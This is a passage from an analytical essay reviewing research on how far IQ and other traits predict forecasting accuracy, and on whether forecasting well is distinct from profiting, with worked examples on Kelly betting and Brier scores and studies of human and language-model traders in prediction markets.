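This tournament was arguably a bad place to look for the effects of IQ, because its volunteers were a select group. Entry required a bachelor's degree, and nearly two-thirds of the volunteers had some postgraduate training. They solved an average of 8.56 of the 12 matrix puzzles, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto, and did about as well on the Cognitive Reflection Test as students at MIT.

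Statisticians call this range restriction. Height is a large advantage in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who scores most among professionals, because they are all tall. Similarly, a sample of graduates includes few people of low ability, so the correlation between ability and forecasting accuracy is weaker in the sample than in the population.

Noise lowers the correlation too. The matrix test had a reliability of 0.71 and the forecasting scores one of 0.88. Dividing by the square root of their product, as in the formula for unreliable measures, gives

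0.23 / √(0.71 × 0.88) ≈ 0.29.

The standard correction for range restriction is

corrected correlation = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1)),

where r is the correlation in the sample and u is the population's standard deviation divided by the sample's. Mellers and colleagues give no figure for the spread of matrix scores in the general population, so u has to be a guess. For r = 0.29, the possibilities look like this:

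| Standard deviation of IQ among the forecasters | u | Corrected correlation | Share of variance in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (no restriction) | 1 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.42 | 17% |
| 7.5 | 2 | 0.52 | 27% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. The corrections raise it well above the uncorrected 5%, so the raw correlation of 0.23 doesn't prove that forecasting has little to do with IQ. The middle rows seem the most plausible for a group of graduates.

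Even after these corrections, forecasting skill isn't the same thing as the ability to solve matrices. If it were, the two sets of scores would have differed only through noise and would have correlated at √(0.71 × 0.88), or 0.79, in this sample. The actual correlation was 0.23. The sample's narrow range of ability can't explain that gap, because the reliabilities come from the same group.

Range restriction affects the other predictors of forecasting accuracy as well as IQ. The tournament began with 1,593 volunteers, and the analysis covers the 743 who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. It leaves out people who got bored and quit, so effort probably matters more in the general population than these data suggest. The volunteers also scored high on open-mindedness and on the knowledge quizzes. Correcting only the IQ correlation for range restriction would therefore bias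 its comparison with the others.

A matrix test also leaves out crystallized intelligence, which includes knowledge of world affairs. After correcting for noise alone, the correlation between the second political quiz and accuracy is 0.27, almost as high as the matrix test's. Counting that knowledge as part of IQ would raise IQ's share of the variance in accuracy by more than half.

### Test scores against track records

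Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, compared how well forecasters' test scores and their records so far predict their future accuracy. They used a later tournament from the same US agency. In 2018, 326 volunteers forecast 188 events. In 2019, 547 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, forecast 398 events.

Among the volunteers, a combined score from four reasoning tests correlated with accuracy at about 0.21, very close to the figure from the Good Judgment Project. The paid workers, only 11% of whom had a bachelor's degree, took just two of those tests. Their accuracy correlated at 0.30 with scores on number series, where people continue a sequence, and at about 0.25 with scores on a numeracy test.

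The 2019 results allow a check on the corrections above that needs no guess about range. Scores from the two halves of the season correlated at 0.66, which implies a reliability of about 0.80 for the whole season. The number series test had one of 0.77. The corrected correlation is then

0.30 / √(0.77 × 0.80) ≈ 0.38,

or about 15% of the variance. That is close to the middle of the table for the graduates, which makes the middle rows a little more believable.

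Forecasters' track records predicted their later accuracy much better than tests did. Himmelstein and colleagues used earlier questions to predict accuracy, then compared those predictions with actual accuracy on later questions.

| Information about the forecaster | Correlation with later accuracy, 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores and background | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Earlier forecasting | 0.41 | 0.55 |
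| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Test scores helped identify good forecasters at the start, when nobody had a record, but past performance was the better guide after only 20 questions had resolved. Once the organisers had a decent record for each person, test scores added nothing. For much of the 2018 season, the most informative part of that record was how many forecasts a person had made. Accuracy became more informative only after about 40 questions.

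The comparison shows that a track record contains lasting information about a forecaster that the tests miss. In almost any task, past results capture more than a test of one underlying ability does. A runner's last ten race times, for example, predict the next one better than a laboratory measurement of the runner's lungs, because the times also reflect training, technique and motivation. A forecaster's track record likewise reflects knowledge, habits and spare time, and the comparison can't separate these from any mental ability beyond IQ.

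The tests were more useful for combining forecasts than these correlations suggest. The average of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than one person's forecast, and it improves if better forecasters get more weight. In 2018, weighting people by their test scores and background alone lowered the average's error by about 12%, almost exactly as much as weighting them by their past accuracy. In 2019, the gain from tests was only about 2%, roughly half the gain from past accuracy.

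### A broader public and more tests

Cognitive test scores have correlated much more strongly with forecasting accuracy among people with no particular interest in politics. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports on two groups who took a long battery of cognitive tests and then made forecasts. Combined in a statistical model, the battery's 20 scores correlated with accuracy at 0.71 among 170 people recruited on Facebook and at about 0.67 among 1,194 people in a study eight months later. A plain average of the scores did almost as well (0.70 in the smaller group).

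A correlation of 0.67 means that the tests account for 45% of the variance, about nine times as much as the matrices did in the Good Judgment Project, where the correlation was 0.23. Range restriction explains only part of the difference. If a correlation of 0.67 holds in a wide population, cutting the spread of ability by a third would lower it to about 0.52, and cutting the spread in half would lower it to about 0.41, which is still well above 0.23.

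One task was enough for a correlation above 0.5, so the main reason isn't that this battery contained more tests than the earlier ones. The task takes two or three minutes and tests "denominator neglect", the tendency to be more impressed by 9 chances in 100 than by 1 in 10 because 9 is the bigger number.

The forecasting task probably matters more. Everyone in each study answered the same questions (15 in the first study, 36 in the second) about numbers that change over time, in areas such as economics, politics and entertainment. For each question they gave several points on a range, such as the value they thought the number had a 25% chance of falling below, rather than a single probability. There were no teams, and in the smaller study all the forecasting took place within one survey, so nobody could gain an advantage by reading the news every day for nine months. Being comfortable with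 numbers and probabilities matters much more in such a task than diligence.

Carelessness might also raise the correlation. The scoring penalty grows in proportion to how far off an answer is, so someone who misreads the instructions or clicks through at random will get a terrible forecasting score, and will also do badly on the cognitive tests. Merkle and colleagues found that their tests were generally more informative about people of below-average proficiency than about those above average, which is consistent with this explanation. Picking out the worst forecasters in a crowd is easier than telling the good from the excellent, so a high correlation across the whole crowd doesn't necessarily mean that the tests can separate the forecasters at the top.

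The team's aim was to find good forecasters quickly, so they worked out which tests to give to whom. In their model, a person's expected score on a test, as a fraction of the maximum, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + a × θ)),

where θ is the person's proficiency in standard deviations from the average, b is how easy the test is, and a is how sharply it separates people. Take a test with b = 0 and a = 1. An average person should get 50% and someone one standard deviation above average 73%, so the score says a lot about which of them took it. With a = 0.2 the figures are 50% and 55%, and the test is nearly useless. With a = 1 but b = 3, they are 95% and 98%. That test is too easy to separate these two, although it would still identify someone two standard deviations below average, who should get 73%.

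An adaptive procedure starts everyone on the test that is most informative about an average person. It estimates the person's proficiency from the result, chooses the remaining test that would be most informative about someone at that level, and repeats. Merkle and colleagues simulated this with the answers of 146 people who had completed every test. The correlation with accuracy rose only from 0.60 to 0.67 between about half an hour and an hour of testing, then levelled off. Most people would have taken the tests in nearly the same order, so a fixed short list would do almost as well. In the smaller study, six scores from tests that took about 17 minutes in total correlated with accuracy at 0.61.

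Those six scores came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a vocabulary test, number series, a numeracy test and two versions of the denominator task. Only some of these could come from an IQ battery. The model treats them all as measures of a single proficiency, an assumption the team call "surely incorrect" but useful for their purpose. We therefore can't tell from the 0.67 how much of forecasting is IQ and how much is skill with probabilities.

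### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

As part of the same project, Himmelstein and a larger team built a one-hour test for finding good forecasters without a long tournament, described in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. They report that it explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. Some specialised abilities, including Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates (how common something is in general), predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for traditional measures of general intelligence.

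The 75% is the share of the differences in people's accuracy that the test explains, not the share of events that the test or a high scorer can foresee. It isn't all due to IQ, because the test includes real forecasting questions as well as cognitive tasks, and people's accuracy on some forecasts is a good guide to their accuracy on others. In the project's first results, from 2024, the whole test explained somewhat over 60% of the variance and the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%, close to the 45% implied by Merkle and colleagues' correlation. On those figures, at least 25 of the 75 percentage points depend on having people make forecasts.

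A 75% share of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.87. Scores that haven't been corrected for noise can correlate that strongly only if their reliabilities multiply to at least 0.75, for instance 0.87 each. So either both sets of scores were unusually reliable, or the 75% describes stable differences in skill after a correction for noise.

The specialised abilities are the most interesting part for the dispute over IQ. A classic test of Bayesian reasoning uses two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and the other with 30%. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back, and 8 turn out to be red. The chance that it is the mostly red bag is

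0.7⁸ × 0.3⁴ / (0.7⁸ × 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁸ × 0.7⁴) ≈ 97%.

People typically give a much lower figure. A forecaster with the same habit will move too little when good evidence arrives.

IQ tests already measure much of what the probability tasks measure. In Merkle and colleagues' smaller study, the denominator task correlated with matrix scores at 0.58, about as high as two IQ subtests usually correlate with each other. *Good judgment* (Yagudin, Grilo and Leech, 2023), a review of alternatives to IQ, cites a correlation of 0.695 between a long test of rational thinking and a composite of IQ-like measures.

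Controlling for intelligence with a noisy test leaves some intelligence uncontrolled. Suppose forecasting depended only on g, with a correlation of 0.7, and that an IQ test and a probability task each correlated with g at 0.8 and had nothing else in common. A regression with both would give each a coefficient of about 0.34. The probability task would seem to add something beyond intelligence, although it measured only g and noise. Better controls reduce this error, and the project's battery did include matrices, number series and a brief general intelligence test. The finding is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

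Yagudin and colleagues doubted that tests of rational thinking had much practical value, because nobody had shown that they predicted important outcomes better than IQ alone. These tests now seem to predict forecasting accuracy better than IQ alone does, which partly answers that complaint.

Most superforecasters did well on the new test, but a third did not score above the 75th percentile. The top fifth of all test-takers made forecasts about as accurate as those of earlier superforecasters. A tournament that lasts for months may reward persistence that a one-hour test doesn't require.

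### Lifespans and market prices

*IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (Dawson, 2025) examined IQ and prediction outside tournaments. It used a survey in which people over 50 in England estimated their own chances of living to a certain age, and compared their answers with official life tables. People in the lowest 2.5% for IQ made errors more than twice as large as people in the highest 2.5%. Because the two groups differ by around 70 IQ points on average, this works out to a reduction in error of only about 15% for each 15 points of IQ.

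The sample is a great strength because it represents ordinary older people rather than keen volunteers. Dawson also used genetic variants associated with intelligence and education, and found the same pattern. This helps address the concern that illness can both lower people's test scores and muddle their expectations, since illness can't change the DNA they were born with. The genetic evidence isn't decisive, because the same variants may also affect schooling and health.

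The task differs from ordinary forecasting, though, because people's estimates were compared with probabilities calculated by statisticians, not with who actually died. The study therefore measures agreement with a good estimate, which is closer to a test of base-rate sensitivity than to a forecasting tournament. A life table also gives only the average chance for people of a certain age and sex, and someone whose parents both lived to 95 may be right to expect better. Dawson allowed for differences in health and lifestyle, but no survey captures everything people know about themselves.

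Corgnet and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting Skills in Experimental Markets*, had people watch the trading in laboratory markets and estimate what the asset was worth. People with higher scores on standard cognitive tests did better, but so did people with good theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking. This skill helped most when prices were far from the asset's value. Prices depend on other people's decisions, so a forecaster who can guess why somebody is buying has an advantage that cognitive tests such as matrix puzzles don't measure. The same may be true of forecasting elections and wars, but a laboratory market is only weak evidence for that.

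### What the rest consists of

In tournaments that last months, IQ seems to account for about 10% to 25% of the stable differences in forecasting skill, or somewhat more if world knowledge counts as part of IQ. In quick forecasts by the general public, cognitive tests account for nearly half, although some of that reflects skill with probabilities. IQ matters most under conditions like those of an IQ test, when everyone has the same short time limit and nobody has practised.

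Effort accounts for a good deal of forecasting skill beyond IQ. In the Good Judgment Project, updating forecasts and deliberation time together had a multiple correlation of 0.54 with accuracy, compared with 0.31 for intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness combined. Some of the correlation with effort may exist because people who find they are good at forecasting have more reason to keep at it.

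The results for training and teamwork don't have that weakness, because Mellers and colleagues assigned people to them at random. Teams shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning, and team membership was more strongly related to accuracy than matrix scores were. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* puts the gain from training at 6% to 11% a year. The lessons covered comparing an event with similar past ones, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. A short online course is unlikely to have raised anyone's general intelligence, so at least some of forecasting skill must be technique. A defender of IQ can reply that practice also raises IQ test scores without making people cleverer, and that a fair comparison would train everyone first.

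It is less certain that forecasting skill depends on people's attitudes to their own opinions. *Predicting progress* describes a three-year tournament in which 520 people forecast trends in global welfare, such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels. Fluid intelligence had limited predictive power, but intellectual humility (recognising the limits of one's knowledge) consistently predicted accuracy, especially where trends were volatile. The humbler forecasters updated their forecasts more often and gave better-calibrated ranges. Yet open-mindedness was among the weakest predictors in the Good Judgment Project, and among the paid workers in 2019 its correlation with accuracy was close to zero. The questionnaire's reliability in that group was only 0.24, so that result is weak evidence either way. According to Yagudin and colleagues, a review by Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), *Talent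 Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, found that forecasting skill was strongly related to fluid intelligence but only weakly related to people's own reports of how they think.

Humility and diligence are also connected, because someone who expects to be wrong has a reason to check the question again and update the forecast. If a statistical model includes both humility and updating, most of the resulting gain in accuracy will appear as an effect of updating, even if humility prompted it.

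Much of forecasting skill remains unexplained. The Good Judgment Project's model included intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork, updating and deliberation, and its multiple correlation was 0.64, which means it explained 41% of the variance. Noise can account for only about another 12%. Nearly half of the variance therefore consists of lasting differences between forecasters that none of these measures captured. Some of these differences may come from intelligence that short tests missed, expertise in particular regions, or better sources of news. Some may come from a talent for judgment that no existing test measures, as people who prefer track records to IQ tests suspect, but nobody has yet isolated it.

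## Are predicting well and profiting from predictions separate abilities?

A forecasting record shows how accurate someone's probabilities are, but results also depend on what the person does with them. Suppose two gamblers both know that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a casino takes bets on heads at even odds, so that a winning bet earns as much as the gambler staked. One stakes 20% of her money on every toss, and the other stakes 50% of his. In a run where 60% of the tosses land heads, the typical growth per toss is

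growth factor = (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4,

where f is the share staked. That comes to 1.02 for a stake of 20% and 0.97 for a stake of 50%, a gain of about 2% a toss against a loss of about 3%. After 100 tosses, 60 of them heads, the cautious gambler has turned $1,000 into about $7,500, and the bold one has $33 left.

Their forecasts are identical, so no scoring rule could separate them. The 20% stake follows the Kelly criterion, a 1956 rule that gives the fastest long-run growth to someone whose probabilities are right. At even odds, the Kelly stake is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning. Anyone who stakes more than about 39% of their money ends a typical run poorer, even though every bet favors them. Overbetting is an easy mistake because the bold gambler's average gain is higher, at 10% a toss against 4%. But only about a quarter of his 100-toss runs make money, and a few of those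 make so much that they pull up the average.

A better forecaster can also make worse decisions. Protecting a crop from frost costs a fruit grower 1 per day, and frost on an unprotected crop costs 10, so protection pays when the chance of frost is above 10%. Over 100 days, the true chance is 4% on 50 days and 16% on the other 50.

| | Low-risk days | High-risk days | Expected Brier score | Expected cost |
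|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 4% | 16% | 0.086 | 70 |
| Forecaster A | 4% | 9% | 0.089 | 100 |
| Forecaster B | 4% | 30% | 0.096 | 70 |

A grower who follows A's forecasts never protects the crop and expects to lose 100. One who follows B's spends 50 on protection on the risky days and expects to lose 20 on the others, for a total of 70. A has the better Brier score because 9% is closer to 16% than 30% is, but 9% is below the threshold at which the grower protects the crop, while 16% is above it.

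There is still a good reason to rank A above B by Brier score. If many growers have different costs, so that their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, A's error misleads those with thresholds between 9% and 16%, while B's misleads those between 16% and 30%, twice as many. If losing the crop costs 1, the average cost of following a forecaster, beyond what a grower with perfect hindsight would pay, is exactly half the forecaster's Brier score. The score therefore measures how useful the forecasts are to a decision-maker we know nothing about, and a particular grower may do better with the forecaster who has the worse score. Both growers apply the same rule and differ only in whose forecasts they use, so this doesn't show that A lacks some ability to exploit predictions, and the gamblers are the better example of a separate skill.

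### What outcomes are worth

The grower's 10% threshold depended on knowing that frost costs 10. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) calls working out such payoffs "judgment" and separates it from prediction. In its model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Judgment takes effort because the person has to work out the payoff in each possible state.

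Suppose the grower wrongly believes that frost costs only 5, and so protects the crop only when the chance is above 20%. The expected cost over the 100 days is then:

| | Believes frost costs 5 | Knows frost costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses A's forecasts | 100 | 100 |
| Uses perfect forecasts | 100 | 70 |

Neither better forecasts nor better judgment saves anything alone, but together they save 30. Agrawal and colleagues likewise conclude that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult, meaning that cheaper or better predictions make judgment more valuable. They also find that in situations with many possible states, the effect depends heavily on whether better predictions let people automate the decision.

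However, much of this judgment is itself prediction. To learn that frost costs 10, the grower has to estimate how much fruit would die and what it would have sold for. The rest is how much the grower minds the loss. This preference may depend on whether the grower has a loan to repay, and no outcome can show that it is wrong.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, has long argued that yes-or-no forecasts leave out the size of what happens. In *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), he recalls telling colleagues that the market would probably rise over the next week, at a time when he had bet heavily on a fall. With a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, the expected change is

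0.7 × 1% − 0.3 × 10% = −2.3%.

The correct forecast for "Will the market rise?" is 70%, but someone who bought shares based on that forecast would lose money on average. Taleb's later paper *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real-World Payoffs* (2020) develops the point. Someone who bets on a yes-or-no question can lose only the stake, while the damage from a war, an epidemic or a crash has no such limit.

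The Brier score barely penalises mistakes about rare disasters. An insurer who estimates the chance of a 1-in-100 disaster at 1 in 1,000 worsens its expected score by 0.00008, the same amount as a forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50.9% chance of heads. But if the disaster costs $1,000 a policy and the insurer charges $1, it loses an average of $9 on every policy. The log score is better here, since it penalises the insurer almost 90 times as much as the coin forecaster.

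Taleb's objection is mostly about the questions used in tournaments. Forecasters can give separate probabilities for a fall of more than 5%, 10% and 20%, and the volunteers Merkle and colleagues studied gave ranges. But whatever the question, extreme events are too rare to test these forecasts well. A forecaster could work for forty years without seeing enough disasters to show whether a probability of 1% or 0.1% was right, even though a single disaster could bankrupt the forecaster's clients.

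### The effects of one's own actions

People making a decision need to know what would happen under each option. A conditional question, such as how likely a stock-market crash is if the Democrats win the next election, comes closer to telling them this than an ordinary question does. But the blogger Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even a good answer may not show whether voting for Democrats hurts the economy, because a bad economy might cause both the win and the crash.

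A perfectly accurate forecast can be completely misleading as advice. Suppose the economy is bad in half of election years and always stays in the same state the following year. The opposition wins 80% of elections in a bad economy and 20% in a good one, but the winner has no effect on the economy. The chance of a bad economy next year is then 80% if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses. Both forecasts are accurate, but a voter who took them as advice would wrongly conclude that electing the opposition harms the economy. Comparing only elections held in the same economic conditions avoids this mistake, because the chance of a bad year is then the same whoever wins.

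Researchers who spoke to Alexander suggested that AI forecasters could do this for many background conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask a person about but manageable for a machine. At least one company is already trying something similar, though no study shows how well it works.

Conditional forecasts are difficult to score because only one of the possible conditions comes true. Prediction markets refund bets when the condition isn't met, and no market can pay out on what a different government would have done. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it as many times as they like to measure that decision's effect. When the institute tested AI systems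 in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. At least in those systems, skill at ordinary forecasting didn't fully carry over to the conditional forecasting people need for making decisions.

Predictions can also change what they predict. *Intelligence Is Not Prediction*, a personal blog post, describes most important decisions as bets on systems that respond to the bet. For example, a government that spends more on schools changes the system whose results it was trying to predict. Being smarter doesn't solve this problem, according to the post.

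Forecasters can often allow for how people will respond to a forecast, so it can still be accurate. Suppose a traffic service announces a probability p of a jam, some drivers take other roads, and the real chance becomes 0.9 − 0.8p. If the service announces 90%, the real chance falls to 18%, but if it announces 50%, the real chance is also 50%, so 50% is an accurate forecast.

Bank runs are harder to handle this way. Imagine that when a respected forecaster puts a bank's chance of failure below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5%. When the forecaster puts it above 50%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, although the first is better for the depositors. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of choice steering.

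*Intelligence Is Not Prediction* also argues that companies shape the world mostly by trying things and adjusting, without rigorous prediction. Trial and error can replace a lot of foresight when failing takes little time or money. A founder with 20 ideas, each with a 10% chance of working, may not know which are good, but trying them all gives an 88% chance that at least one works. If each failure takes a year, the founder can't try them all and needs to predict which are worth trying.

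### Is choosing well just more prediction?

Someone who could predict all the consequences of every possible action, including how they would feel about them, would only have to pick the best action. On this view, profiting from predictions is just applying prediction to one's own choices. The example of the bold gambler supports this view. He knows the chance of heads but would probably be far off in predicting how much money he is likely to have after 100 tosses. He makes a bad decision because he gets this second prediction wrong, and forecasting tournaments don't test predictions of that kind.

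The argument assumes that the person already has a list of possible actions. In Chen's olive-press story, two people have the same forecast but only one thinks of renting out presses, which suggests that thinking of possible actions is a large part of profiting from a forecast. A defender of the argument could answer that the other person would have predicted the profit correctly if somebody had suggested the idea, but people in business can't count on somebody suggesting it.

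Weakness of will is even harder to explain as a failure of prediction. A gambler may know the right stake, correctly predict that doubling it after every loss will ruin him, and double it anyway. An investor may expect the market to recover and still sell at the bottom out of fear. People can forecast their own weakness and guard against it, such as by leaving most of their money at home, but that also takes some willpower. Many people would call such a gambler undisciplined rather than unintelligent. If they are right, results are an imperfect measure of intelligence even when luck and money don't affect them.

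The claim that choosing is predicting is therefore mostly right, but it doesn't follow that a person's forecasting record is a good guide to how well they make decisions. Decisions require forecasts of payoffs, one's own actions and other people's reactions. A person might be much better or much worse at these than at forecasting elections, and only evidence on both accuracy and results can show how often that happens.

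### Traders who were right and lost money

On Polymarket and Kalshi, the largest prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 85 cents implies a chance of about 85%. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a 2026 study in which Joshua Della Vedova analysed 222 million Polymarket trades. Small traders picked the winning side more often than automated traders did (51.3% of the time versus 49.9%), but they lost money while the automated traders made $133 million.

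Della Vedova splits each trade into direction (choosing the side that wins) and execution (getting a good price). Among human traders, the two skills shared less than 1% of their variance. On its face, this is very strong evidence that predicting and profiting are separate abilities.

But a trader can usually pick the winning side and still forecast badly. Someone who buys contracts at 85 cents and wins 80% of the time loses 5 cents a contract on average, while someone who buys at 50 cents and wins 55% of the time makes 5 cents. The first trader's mistake is a forecasting mistake, because an 80% chance isn't worth 85 cents. Quantpedia also reports that no type of trader was more accurate than the prices implied, so the small traders hadn't out-forecast anyone, which a Brier score would have shown but a hit rate couldn't.

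Some of what Della Vedova counts as execution may also be foresight. The automated traders entered more than eight days before a contract resolved, and casual traders about three days before. Timing accounted for roughly 70% of the automated traders' advantage. A trader who buys at 50 cents before everyone else pushes the price to 85 may have worked something out early. In 14.1 million stock-option contracts, direction and execution were again separate, but accuracy and profit rose together. Option traders also choose the price level and the date they bet on, which gives a good forecaster more ways to profit. The label "automated" is also rough. According to LeCompte, in *Prediction Versus Execution*, it covers any account with over 50 trades a day or over 1,000 in total, which would include some people who trade heavily by hand.

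Some traders profit without an opinion about the event. A market maker offers to buy a contract at 48 cents and sell it at 52, and earns 4 cents when traders accept both offers. The risk is that better-informed traders will accept only the offers that are too generous. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) used 41.6 million Kalshi trades to show that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly resolve "no", and that market makers' gains from this offset their losses to informed traders. Profiting this way still takes some foresight, though a market maker could manage with only the belief that "yes" is usually overpriced.

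Traders can also try to predict prices instead of events. Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less* reports on 21,936 accounts that traded on the 2026 world championship of the video game Dota 2. The 5,004 accounts whose results came mainly from buying and selling contracts made a combined $7.6 million, and this approach was more profitable than picking a winner and waiting. These traders needed to anticipate what other traders would think next, a skill that also helped people in the laboratory markets Corgnet and colleagues ran.

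Other research finds a closer link between accuracy and profit. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* summarises a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts between 2023 and 2025 that classed 3.1% as skilled traders. Together with market makers, another 0.1% of accounts, they earned more than 30% of the profits. The Jerusalem Post adds that the skilled traders tended to react first to news and to move prices towards the eventual outcome. Their profits seem to come from knowing more than the market does. About 44% of them were still classed as skilled in later data, far more than luck would produce if only a few percent of accounts qualify.

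Traders can also make large profits without forecasting skill. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* mentions a US serviceman who made more than $400,000 from classified information about the planned capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It also mentions a French investigation into whether someone aimed a hair dryer at an airport temperature sensor and profited from weather contracts. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* recommends excluding contracts that tempt people to influence the outcome. Excluding them would also make profits a better measure of forecasting skill.

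### Turning accuracy into profit

The gamblers' problem of how much to stake also arises in prediction markets. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out what a trader has to do to be sure of turning better forecasts into an expected profit. Let p be the trader's probability, q the market's price and t the true chance. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, the trader should buy contracts in proportion to p − q, betting on "no" if this is negative. The expected profit from p − q contracts, before fees and price movements, is

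(p − q)(t − q) = ½ × [(q − t)² − (p − t)² + (p − q)²].

The first two terms on the right are the trader's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The last is the squared difference between the trader's forecast and the market's, which can't be negative. Anyone who forecasts better than the market will therefore make money on average by following the trading rule. Gu and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial variations, it is the only rule that guarantees this under the Brier score. Every other proper scoring rule has its own version of the trading rule.

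The formula also shows how a worse forecaster can profit. In one of their examples, the trader's forecast is 90%, the market price is 50% and the true probability is 60%. The trader's expected Brier score is 0.08 worse than the market's, but the squared disagreement is 0.16. The expected profit is half the difference between those two numbers, or 4 cents. The trader is much too confident but on the right side of the price. This overconfidence is survivable with small fixed stakes, but it can be ruinous if stakes grow with confidence, as they do under the Kelly criterion. A Kelly bettor who believed the 90% would stake 80% of their money each time, and over many bets it would shrink by about 25% a bet.

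Gu and colleagues point out that it is hard to collect enough human forecasts alongside market prices, so they used 94,453 forecasts from 18 language models. For one version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was more accurate than the market, their comparisons imply roughly these returns from the same forecasts:

| How the simulation staked its money | Return |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the disagreement with the market | +39% |
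| By a simplified version of the Kelly criterion | +15% |
| On the largest disagreements across all markets | +9% |
| Less where the disagreement was larger | 0% |
| By the full Kelly criterion | −100% |

This is strong evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine profit. A version of GPT-5.5 that was less accurate than the market still made 17% under the first rule, because it disagreed with the market a lot and was on the right side often enough. The simulations assumed that trades don't move the price, which overstates all the returns.

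The team then let Gemini 3 trade $200 of real money on Kalshi for 26 days, and it finished with $360.67. The gain was 80%, or 24% without the three best and three worst trades. About nine-tenths of the gain came from being more accurate than the market and the rest from disagreement. A month of trading with $200 can show that the rule stays profitable after fees and at real prices, but not how large its advantage is.

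The results also show that once a trader has good probabilities, using them well can take only one line of arithmetic. This is because traders in a prediction market know which actions are available and what each pays in dollars, and they can stake any amount. A founder deciding whom to hire has none of these advantages. Prediction markets are therefore a good test of whether people can size their bets, but not of whether they can think of a plan or judge its value.

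### Language models as traders

Prophet Arena, the University of Chicago's forecasting benchmark, scores language models on accuracy and simulated returns. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave 23 models the same news and market prices for 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport. Their simulation then spent $1 on each contract, on whichever side the model's forecast made better value. For five representative models, the results were:

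| Forecaster | Brier score | Returned per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.81 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | $0.90 |

The most accurate of the five models also earned the most, and the least accurate earned the least. The rankings by accuracy and by return differ, as Yang and colleagues emphasise, but the rank correlation is 0.7. Grok 4's low return could easily be noise, since the margins of error are 5 cents for Grok and 10 for Claude.

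All five models lost money, including the one that was more accurate than the market. The staking rule probably explains much of this, because it requires a bet on every contract, even when the model and the market almost agree, and stakes the same amount whether the disagreement is small or large. Someone who believed the market prices would have got back 90 cents per dollar bet, which suggests that trading costs took about 10 cents. Compared with that 90-cent return, GPT-5 gained 4 cents per dollar from its forecasts.

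Profit also depends on how good the other traders are. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) evaluates US election forecasts by the returns of an imaginary investor who believed them. An investor who believed Polymarket's prices and traded on Kalshi made 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contest, but lost money on the governor races. In the Senate races, where models and markets mostly agreed, an investor who believed the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight made 5 cents per dollar, and one who believed *The Economist*'s model lost 7. Even an excellent forecaster earns almost nothing when the market is equally good, so a low return may reflect an accurate market rather than a poor forecast.

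In *Prediction Arena*, a separate project with a similar name, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi between January and March 2026. The models made their own trading decisions and could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money, with losses of 16.0% to 30.8%.

The same models also traded on Polymarket for the last month, where they could choose from the whole exchange instead of a fixed list. Their average loss was only 1.1%. As with the human traders, the share of bets won was a poor guide to profit without the prices paid. One version of Grok won 71% of its settled bets and lost 1.9%, while GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, won 11% and lost 0.1%.

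Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the first trade in each market mattered most, followed by the ability to add money to bets that were going to win. Some models won over 80% of the bets they increased, and others under 40%. The amount of research a model did made no clear difference. If that ranking is right, trading success depends more on predicting well than on exploiting predictions, though both matter. However, six models are far too few to be sure, and the models' order changed during the contest. Grok finished down 20.0%, but it would have looked like a very good trader if the contest had ended on 6 February, when it was up 15.5%. Gu and colleagues' simulations show that newer models are considerably stronger, and they would probably do better now.

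### The profits of AI forecasting firms

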